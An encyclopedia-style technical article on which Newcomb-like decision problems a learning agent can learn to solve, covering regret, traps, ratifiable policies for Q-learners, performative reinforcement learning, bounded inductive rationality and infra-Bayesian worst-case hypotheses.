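# Which Newcomb-like problems can a learning agent solve? Learnability and the pseudocausality condition

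## Newcomb's problem as a problem to be learned

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which an agent's payoff depends on an earlier prediction of what the agent will do. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in 1969. There are now many related puzzles, called Newcomb-like problems, in which the prediction may also be about what the agent would do in situations that never occur.

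Most writing on these problems asks what an agent should choose once it knows the rules. A smaller body of work asks whether an agent that starts without knowing the rules can learn from experience to do as well as the rules allow. Much of that work uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for agents whose models of the world are all incomplete. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory solves the Newcomb-like problems, or "at least a very large class of those problems". The size of that class depends mostly on the pseudocausality condition, which roughly requires that if a predictor is wrong about the agent, there is some chance that the error will be revealed.

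### Two boxes and two answers

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
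|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from the fact that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates that, for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 on average and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximises this kind of average, which weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act.

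The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. A friend who had looked inside it and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million was there, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers does little to show that one-boxing is rational, just as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that buying the ticket makes people rich. Under causal decision theory, a rational agent weighs outcomes by what its act would bring about, and so takes both boxes, because its act today cannot affect yesterday's prediction.

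Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. But the two camps can agree about which disposition to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal decision theorist can accept that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that the act of one-boxing is itself irrational. Learning is one way to acquire dispositions, so much of what follows concerns questions on which the two camps can agree.

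### The transparent versions

If the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, "what the agent will do" becomes ambiguous, because the agent might do one thing on seeing the million and another on seeing an empty box. The predictor's rule therefore has to specify which of these situations the prediction is about.

In *full-box-dependent* transparent Newcomb, the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In *empty-box-dependent* transparent Newcomb, the predictor leaves the million out if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing the box empty. Against a perfect predictor, the agent's four ways to play earn the following:

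| On seeing the million | On seeing it missing | Full-box-dependent | Empty-box-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

To win the full-box-dependent game, an agent must leave a visible $1,000 behind every time it plays. The best policy in the empty-box-dependent game includes leaving with nothing if the box is empty, but an agent with this policy never sees an empty box. This difference matters a lot for a learner because, with a perfect predictor, only the empty-box-dependent version satisfies the pseudocausality condition.

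### What the learner does not know

The classical debate assumes that the agent already knows a great deal about the problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the agent knows how the predictor fills the box and that the prediction is reliable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also stipulates that the agent knows every aspect of the scenario. Both classical arguments depend on this knowledge. The evidential calculation uses the predictor's 95% accuracy, and the causal argument requires the agent to know that nobody will touch the opaque box after the choice.

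A learner has only a record of the boxes it took and the money it got. An agent that has one-boxed forty times and found a million dollars each time has good evidence about one-boxing but none about two-boxing, which it can get only by two-boxing. So the learner has to face the problem repeatedly. Each run is an *episode*, and the question is how well the agent does over many episodes, including what it loses by experimenting.

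At each step the agent takes an action from a finite set $A$ and receives an observation from a finite set $O$. A *history* is a finite sequence of these action–observation pairs. A *policy* specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents learn from the consequences of their actions, an environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The agent's policy therefore affects what happens only through the actions the agent actually takes.

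A *policy-dependent environment* drops that restriction, so the probability of the next observation may depend on the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical example, in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day and other drivers cannot tell which. The careful days have fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, and the data favour careful driving. But once a manufacturer puts many careful cars on the road, people learn that they are timid and cut them off, so careful driving loses part of the advantage measured in the experiment. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) goes further and studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

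A predictor that only looks up what the agent did in earlier episodes and predicts the same again does not make an environment policy-dependent. The ordinary definition of an environment covers it, because past actions are part of the history. In the transparent versions of the problem, however, the agent sees the box before it acts, and no function of past actions alone can determine what it sees, because that depends on what the agent would do next, or on what it would have done had the box looked different.

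### The formal definition

Infra-Bayesian work on these problems uses the following definition. Let an episode have $H$ steps. Write $O^{<H}$ for the set of observation sequences shorter than $H$, $\Pi_H$ for the set of policies $\pi: O^{<H} \to A$, and $\Delta O$ for the set of probability distributions over observations. A *Newcombian problem* is a map

$$\nu: \Pi_H \times O^{<H} \to \Delta O$$

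together with a loss function $L: (A \times O)^H \to [0,1]$, which scores each complete episode from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Given the whole policy and the observations so far, $\nu$ returns the odds for the next observation. It has no separate slot for actions, because the policy and the past observations already determine them.

A policy $\pi$ and a problem $\nu$ together determine a probability distribution $\nu^\pi$ over complete episodes. A policy is *optimal* for $\nu$ if no other policy has a lower expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[L]$.

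Newcomb's original problem has one step and two policies, and the observation is the sum received. $\nu$ returns $1,000,000 with certainty for the one-boxing policy and $1,000 with certainty for the two-boxing policy. If the first sum has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1, one-boxing is optimal. The transparent versions need two steps. At the first step, the agent does nothing and sees a full or an empty box. At the second, it chooses and sees its winnings. In the full-box-dependent version, $\nu$ returns "full" at the first step exactly when $\pi(\text{full})$ is to take one box.

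A causal decision theorist could fairly object that the formal version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor leaves out the payoff on which the dominance argument relies, the $1,001,000 for two-boxing when the opaque box is full. The map $\nu$ contains no information about what would happen if an agent with one policy acted like an agent with another. This modelling choice favours one-boxing. But the definition of optimality ranks policies, and a causal decision theorist may agree that one-boxing is the better disposition to have. The definition does not settle whether each act that an optimal policy prescribes is also rational on its own.

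The definition also compares whole policies as judged before any observation. An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy that was best by that judgment, even when an observation makes another action look better. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy described on AXRP. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying looks like a loss of $100. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse at that point, though they would have bound themselves to pay beforehand if they could. An updateless agent pays without having bound itself. The winning policy in empty-box-dependent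 transparent Newcomb also requires updatelessness, because the agent must leave $1,000 beside a box it can see is empty.

### Regret, learnability and traps

Over $n$ episodes the agent can change its conduct in the light of what it has seen. Its overall policy therefore breaks up into a series of single-episode policies, each of which may depend on the observations from earlier episodes, and $\nu$ applies afresh to each. If $h_k$ is the record of episode $k$, the mean loss is

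$$L_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} L(h_k).$$

An agent that two-boxes in the first 10 of 1,000 episodes of Newcomb's problem and one-boxes in the rest has a mean loss of 0.01. An agent that knew the rules from the start would have a mean loss of 0. The difference between these losses is the *regret*, here 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero if the number of episodes grows while the agent still two-boxes in only ten of them.

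The theory of learning in ordinary environments has the same idea at its centre, usually with one endless run in place of episodes. There the losses $\ell_0, \ell_1, \ldots$ of successive steps add up with weights that decline over time:

$$L^\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \ell_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant future counts, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected total loss minus the lowest expected total loss that any policy achieves in $\mu$. The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes a bird with three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If the loss is 1 when the bird gets no seeds and 0 when it does, a bird that always steps on the second lever has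 a regret of 0.4.

That bird could do better if it knew the levers. Since it doesn't, the fair test is whether one way of behaving does well whatever the levers are. A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret tends to zero in every environment of the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1. In this limit, the loss from any fixed number of experiments also tends to zero. A hundred steps of pure trial and error add at most $1-\gamma^{100}$ to the total loss, which is about 0.095 when $\gamma = 0.999$ and about 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.9999$. Any class of lever problems is learnable, because the bird can mostly step on the lever with the best record and try the others less and less often.

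An agent cannot safely learn by experiment if its first action can do permanent damage. Consider a class of two environments. In the first, an agent that goes left at the opening step has a loss of 0 at every later step, and an agent that goes right has a loss of 1 at every later step. In the second, the losses are swapped. Each environment is trivially learnable on its own, but the class containing both is not learnable. Nothing the agent knows before the opening step distinguishes them, so it must go left with the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is then $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second, and one of these is at least one half for every value of $\gamma$. A state that keeps regret away from zero in this way is a *trap*. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes traps as a big open question for both theories, since neither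 has a good account of how an agent should act where traps may exist, and the real world has many of them, most notably death.

The theory of Newcomb-like problems relies heavily on episodes because of traps. When each episode starts fresh, one bad episode adds at most $1/n$ to the mean loss. Without fresh starts, Newcomb's problem can itself become a trap. For example, a predictor might make its prediction once, from the agent's policy in the first episode, and use it to decide whether the opaque box is full in all later episodes. If the class also contains a contrary predictor that rewards first-episode two-boxers, the agent must make an irreversible choice without knowing which option is better, as at the fork between left and right.

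Ordinary theory has useful results for environments without traps. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) gives general conditions under which some agent attains the best possible long-run reward in every member of a known countable family of environments. The tutorial on the bird and its levers states a related proposition: if a countable class is learnable, an agent can learn it by giving every environment in the class positive prior probability and following the policy with the lowest expected loss under that prior.

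All of these guarantees cover only environments in the agent's hypothesis class, and it is hard to include a predictor of the agent in such a class. Kosoy explained on AXRP that a learner has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner itself, which rules out any hypothesis that contains an exact model of the learner. Even a correct forecast of its own behaviour might not help an agent that could read the forecast and do the opposite. The agent therefore cannot fully predict an environment that predicts it, and the true environment lies outside its hypothesis class. The usual guarantees then no longer apply, and Bell and colleagues proved that in some Newcomb-like environments standard learning algorithms cannot converge to any optimal policy.

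## What ordinary reinforcement learning converges to

The limits that Bell and colleagues proved apply to the most common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner may or may not come to one-box, depending on whether the predictor foresees the action itself or only the probabilities with which the agent chooses, which most descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't specify.

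### Learners that put values on actions

Bell and colleagues call their kind of policy-dependent environment a *Newcomblike decision process*. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor. In an ordinary process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, but here they may also depend on the agent's policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. The paper works mainly with *continuous* processes, where a small change in these probabilities changes the transitions and rewards only slightly. An environment that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour meets this condition.

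The learner stores a number $Q(a)$ for each action in each state. In a problem with a single state and no future to worry about, it updates the number for the action it has just taken by

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t(a) + \alpha_t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff it received and $\alpha_t$ is a learning rate. If $\alpha_t$ is one over the number of times the learner has tried the action, $Q$ is simply that action's average payoff so far. With more states, the update adds an estimate of what the next state is worth.

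The learner also has to try actions that look worse. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks another at random. A *softmax* learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. At a high "temperature" $\beta$ it chooses almost uniformly at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. In both cases the experimenting fades out over time.

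The main theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly inferior estimate tends to zero. It also assumes that the learner's estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges to a policy $\pi_\infty$, then $Q(a)$ tends to $q_{\pi_\infty}(a)$, the true expected return of taking $a$ in an environment that responds to $\pi_\infty$. Bell and colleagues prove that Q-learning and two related update rules have accurate estimates in every continuous process, provided that the learner stores its estimates in a table, tries every action infinitely often and lowers its learning rates at a suitable speed.

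### Ratifiable policies

A policy $\pi$ is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability is among the best actions given that the agent follows $\pi$:

$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(a').$$

The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophical decision theory, where ratificationists hold, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best ones given that decision. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner meeting the two assumptions converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. To see why, suppose some action is worse than the best by $\delta$ under the limiting policy. The learner's estimates are accurate in the limit, so the estimated gap is eventually at least $\delta/2$. The learner is also greedy in the limit, so its probability of taking the worse action tends to zero, and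 the limiting policy does not take it.

For Newcomb's problem Bell and colleagues use smaller prizes. The transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque box 10 or nothing. (On the loss scale, 15 points count as 0 and no points as 1.) The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability $p$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $10p+5$, so two-boxing is 5 points better under every policy. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box with certainty. Yet the average payoff of a policy is

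$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5+5p,$$

which rises from 5 points for a sure two-boxer to 10 for a sure one-boxer. An agent that held to $p=0.9$ would earn 9.5 points an episode, but its records would show an average of 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, and a greedy learner cannot stay at a policy that its records condemn. Newcomb's problem in this form is therefore one in which ordinary learners cannot converge to the optimal policy.

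The theorem restricts which policies the learner can converge to, but it does not show that the learner ends up two-boxing. Consider an ε-greedy learner that has mostly one-boxed and estimates each action's value by the plain average of its past rewards. Its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. Each time it two-boxes as an experiment it gets about 15, which eventually raises its estimate for two-boxing above 10. It then two-boxes deliberately, gets 5, and the estimate falls again. Roughly one reward of 5 cancels one of 15, so deliberate two-boxing stays about as rare as experimental two-boxing, and both die out as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The learner one-boxes in nearly every episode, but its policy never converges. This is consistent with a further theorem in the paper, on the long-run frequencies of actions, which allows an action to have frequency zero even though it looks better on every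 trial, if it gives a lower reward once the agent adopts it. A learner that starts out two-boxing, however, gets 5 points for it and almost always nothing when it experiments with one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing.

If the learner stops trying some action after finitely many attempts, its estimate for that action may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that the policy it converges to then has to satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good. Every policy that never randomises satisfies this condition, including one-boxing. So a learner can settle on one-boxing in the policy-reading version because it stopped checking the alternative, though the theorem gives no reason to expect that outcome over others.

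### Death in Damascus

A ratifiable policy can be optimal. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the same city as Death tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city based on a prediction of the man's choice. In Bell and colleagues' version, survival is worth 10 points, the man's policy is to stay with probability $d$, and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability. Staying pays $10(1-d)$ on average and fleeing pays $10d$. These are equal only at $d=1/2$, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, since the average payoff $20d(1-d)$ peaks there at 5 points.

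An ε-greedy learner nevertheless cannot converge to the coin toss, because it always puts most of its probability on one city. When it favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo comes to look better and the learner switches. The same thing then happens in Aleppo. Over the long run it may spend half its episodes in each city, as it would by tossing the coin, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it earns only $20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.2$ points an episode, against 5 for the coin, because Death responds to the learner's current policy and not to its long-run record.

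Softmax learners do better here because they can maintain intermediate action probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5 points. The expected reward is $10(1-d)$ for staying and $5+5d$ for fleeing. These are equal at $d=1/3$, which is again the optimal policy. Over many thousands of simulated runs of 5,000 episodes each, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

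In continuous processes, a ratifiable policy always exists. Fixing the environment as it is under a policy $\pi$ gives an ordinary decision process, whose optimal policies form a non-empty, convex set. The map from $\pi$ to this set satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some policy belongs to its own set and is therefore ratifiable. Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. For example, if Death goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, then Aleppo is the only good choice when $d \ge 1/2$ and Damascus is the only good choice when $d < 1/2$, so no policy is ratifiable.

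Even when a ratifiable policy exists, learners may not converge to it, and this includes softmax learners. Bell and colleagues built a three-action *Repellor Problem* whose only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly at random. Near that policy, each action's payoff rises steeply with the agent's probability of taking it, so an action that becomes slightly more likely than the others has a higher payoff and becomes more likely still. Away from it, each action's payoff is the probability of the next action in a cycle, which keeps the agent's policy changing. They proved that a large family of learners, including softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero, almost surely doesn't converge to the ratifiable policy. They conjecture that learners also fail to converge in a more natural case, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a loss subtracts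 ten times as much as a win adds. In simulations of that game, the learners' policies cycled, and the cycles of the ε-greedy learners grew longer and longer.

### Predicting the action or reading the policy

Vanessa Kosoy holds that a classical reinforcement learner succeeds in the original Newcomb problem when it faces the problem repeatedly, but that classical learners fail in other Newcomb-like games. An experiment by Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) supports the first claim. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, they ran unmodified learning algorithms on a version of the problem, and the algorithms reached the solution with maximum expected utility, which in this debate usually means one-boxing. This result seems to contradict the ratifiability theorem.

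The two results are about different predictors. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that in most versions of the problem the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. If the accuracy is $c$ and the prizes are as above, one-boxing pays $10c$ on average and two-boxing pays $5c + 15(1-c) = 15 - 10c$. Neither average depends on the policy, so the learner can estimate both by trial and error, and it will one-box whenever $c > 0.75$. One-boxing pays 10 points and two-boxing pays 5 if the predictor is perfect, whereas they pay $10p$ and $10p+5$ with the policy-reading predictor.

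| | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average payoff of a policy | Ratifiable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees the action perfectly | 10 | 5 | $5+5p$ | one-box |
| Predictor reads the probability $p$ | $10p$ | $10p+5$ | $5+5p$ | two-box |

Every policy earns the same in both versions, so the best policy is also the same, but the agent gets different evidence when it experiments. A predictor that foresees the action leaves the box empty whenever the agent occasionally two-boxes as an experiment. If the predictor only reads the policy, it still fills the box at the usual rate, and the agent gets 15 points by two-boxing when the box is full.

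Suppose an intermediate predictor foresees the action with probability $m$ and otherwise predicts at random using the agent's own probabilities, where $p$ is the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then pays $10m + 10(1-m)p$ and two-boxing pays $5 + 10(1-m)p$, so one-boxing pays $10m - 5$ more. The only ratifiable policy is therefore one-boxing when $m > 1/2$ and two-boxing when $m < 1/2$, although a policy's average payoff is $5+5p$ for every $m$.

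Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. In the formal definition of a Newcombian problem used in infra-Bayesian work, policies don't randomise within an episode. A learner that experiments therefore has to draw its policy before the episode begins, and the environment responds to the policy it drew rather than to the probabilities. Kosoy's statement is correct for that setting.

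The result also depends on what the learner assigns values to. Aryal and colleagues used a predictor that reads the agent's policy, but their infra-Bayesian agent knew the rules from the start and compared the payoffs of whole policies, so it one-boxed once the predictor's accuracy passed 55%. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, observes that an agent that repeats choices that have gone well for it in earlier Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. This favours one-boxing if the agent repeats a policy, or an action that the predictor foresees.

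An environment may also respond to the learning rule behind the agent's current action probabilities. In an example by Alexander and colleagues, the environment runs the agent's program on a copy of the agent's history with every past reward set to zero. The agent gains a point if it would have acted the same way and loses one otherwise. A learner therefore loses a point whenever past rewards have changed its action, even if what it learned from them was to ignore rewards. Bell and colleagues' model excludes such cases because its environments respond only to the agent's current policy.

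### Policies that change their environment

A growing literature on *performative reinforcement learning* studies settings where the deployed policy changes the environment that produces the learner's data, as when a traffic-routing system shifts the congestion it is meant to avoid. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is the same fixed point as ratifiability. Most of this research is on algorithms that reach stable policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several learners at once and shows that standard policy-gradient methods get close to a stable equilibrium in one class of games.

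In Newcomb's problem, stability is the wrong target for an agent that wants the 10 points. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead targeted the optimal policy and gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that converges to it. Their learner changes its policy slightly, measures the effect on total payoff, including any change in the environment's response, and moves the policy in the direction that raises the payoff. In the policy-reading Newcomb problem, going from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.6$ raises the average payoff from 7.5 to 8 points, so this kind of learner would move towards one-boxing.

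The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that every state come up often enough, and that the objective include a bonus for randomness that is large compared with the policy's influence on the environment. The more the environment depends on the policy, the larger this bonus has to be, and the further the guaranteed optimum moves from the policy with the highest plain payoff. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strongly Newcomb-like problems.

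In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks what kinds of stability are possible when the environment can respond to the policy in an arbitrary, even discontinuous, way. The agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. For example, no single policy is ratifiable against the Death who always goes to the likelier city. But an agent that picks $d=0.499$ or $d=0.501$ with equal probability earns 4.99 points on average, and no fixed policy could earn more than 5 in the environments this creates, so the mixture is very nearly stable. For problems with several states, Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always reaches a *local* form of stability, which rules out gains only to first order, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Full stability may be impossible, since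 he constructs a problem in which, whatever the mixture, some policy would do better by at least a fixed positive amount.

Against a predictor that reads the agent's policy, a mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing is stable only if it almost never one-boxes. An agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ would gain $5p$ points by switching to two-boxing while the environment stays the same.

### Bounded inductive rationality

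The usual test of a learner is low regret. Much of the literature on repeated choice measures regret by comparing the reward the agent received with the reward another option would have given in the same round, all else being equal, rather than with the reward of the best policy. This measure can be called *action regret*.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a problem on which any given agent does badly by this measure. A safe option pays 0.5 for certain. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the safe option gets 0.5 when it could have had 1, and one that takes the risky option gets 0 when it could have had 0.5. Its action regret is therefore 0.5 in every round, unless it can randomise in a way the environment can't foresee. Always taking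 the safe option is still the best policy available, and its regret in the ordinary sense is zero.

Unpredictable randomness would restore low action regret, and Oesterheld and colleagues grant that AI systems nearly always have it. They object to making it a requirement of rationality, partly because low action regret can be the wrong goal even then. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays $1/4 + p/2$, where $p$ is again the probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more. The expected reward is

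$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{(1-p)\,p}{4},$$

which grows with $p$ all the way to 1. The better option in any round is to two-box, so the action regret is the extra $p/4$ times the probability $p$ of having missed it, or $p^2/4$. That grows with $p$ too.

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected reward | Expected loss | Action regret | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
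| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises action regret here picks the policy with the lowest reward. A causal decision theorist may reply that two-boxing was right in each round, given what was in the boxes. But minimising action regret can fail to secure a high reward even when two-boxing has no advantage. If both options give a reward of $1/4+p/2$, every agent has zero action regret, including one that earns a third of the maximum.

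Oesterheld and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with untaken options and judge an agent by forecasts it can check. In each round the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward for it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to satisfy two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
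- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises on those tests must grow without limit.

The second condition prevents the agent from meeting the first by expecting little and earning little. To show that such agents exist, the paper constructs one from an auction. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to their wealth, and the highest bidder determines the agent's choice. It pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so a broke hypothesis can bid again later. The resulting agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses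 it considers.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option yields at least a known reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least that amount. They conclude that their agents learn to one-box. The hypothesis "take one box and expect the million" is correct every time the agent tests it, while one that predicts a higher reward for two-boxing fails its tests.

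This argument, too, depends on what the predictor can foresee. An agent that runs the auction doesn't randomize, so a predictor that knows its program can foresee each test, and taking one box implies $p=1$ and a reward of 0.75. If the agent instead one-boxed only on the outcome of a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee, a round of one-boxing would give a reward of $1/4+p/2$. For small $p$ that is little more than 0.25, so the theorem would guarantee no more than the reward of an agent that always two-boxes.

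When the predictor is another learner, the criterion allows many outcomes. Two agents that satisfy it and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can converge to mutual cooperation, even though each cares only about the current round. They can also converge to many other patterns in which both get more than they could secure alone. The criterion doesn't support updateless choice, because it depends only on the reward of the current round. In repeated counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed heads, the hypothesis that recommends refusing to pay accurately promises a higher reward than one that recommends paying.

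## Hypotheses judged by their worst case

In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, a hypothesis promises a reward for a choice and need not describe the environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes at least part of the environment and may leave the rest open. The agent rates a policy by the worst result the hypothesis allows.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and revises these probabilities as observations come in. The standard guarantees for such learners require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) cites a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins for this case. If the learner keeps to one policy, its predictions eventually match the true probabilities, although its beliefs about what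 would have happened under other policies may stay wrong.

The same essay shows what can happen without a grain of truth. A learner assumes that the flips of a coin are independent, with an unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this estimate tends to 1/2, which is the best the learner's hypotheses can do. But suppose the coin lands in runs of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, 21 of the 31 flips have been heads, so the learner gives another head probability 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the learner favours heads for the first 11 of them. In every later run it favours the wrong side for about the first third of the flips, and because the runs keep doubling in length,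 its predictions never settle.

An agent that faces its own predictor is unlikely to have a grain of truth, since it cannot hold an exact model of itself. One reader of the essay objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate a hypothesis to test it. Suppose an unknown function assigns to every network either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell the two apart by asking about a network of $n$ points in which every pair is linked. The answer is $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply conceded the logical point but noted that such classes are contrived, and that nobody could in practice specify a learnable class containing an exact description of the real universe.

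### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that is closed, meaning it contains the limits of its members, and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of them. It represents *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the agent has no grounds for choosing one distribution in the set over another.

Take an urn with 100 balls, each red or black, of which the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. The expected loss for a credal set $C$ is the highest expected loss under any member,

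$$\mathbb{E}_C[L] = \max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[L],$$

and the agent picks the option for which this number is lowest. Say that a wrong bet on the colour of the next ball has a loss of 1, a correct bet a loss of 0, and declining to bet a loss of 0.3.

| Option | Worst case with at most 25 red | Worst case with nothing known |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bet on red | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0.3 | 0.3 |

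The agent bets on black if it knows about the limit of 25, and declines if it knows nothing. Convexity makes no difference to these choices. The expected loss under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expected losses under each, so adding mixtures to a set cannot raise the maximum expected loss.

On AXRP, Kosoy used an example to explain why the agent doesn't average over the credal set and use the resulting distribution. Take an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is zero. The credal set contains all distributions that satisfy this, whatever they predict for the other bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for any computer. Any average over the set would make definite predictions about those other bits, which might be badly wrong.

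An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over its hypotheses. If hypothesis $i$ has the credal set $C_i$ and weight $\zeta_i$, the agent minimises

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \max_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[L].$$

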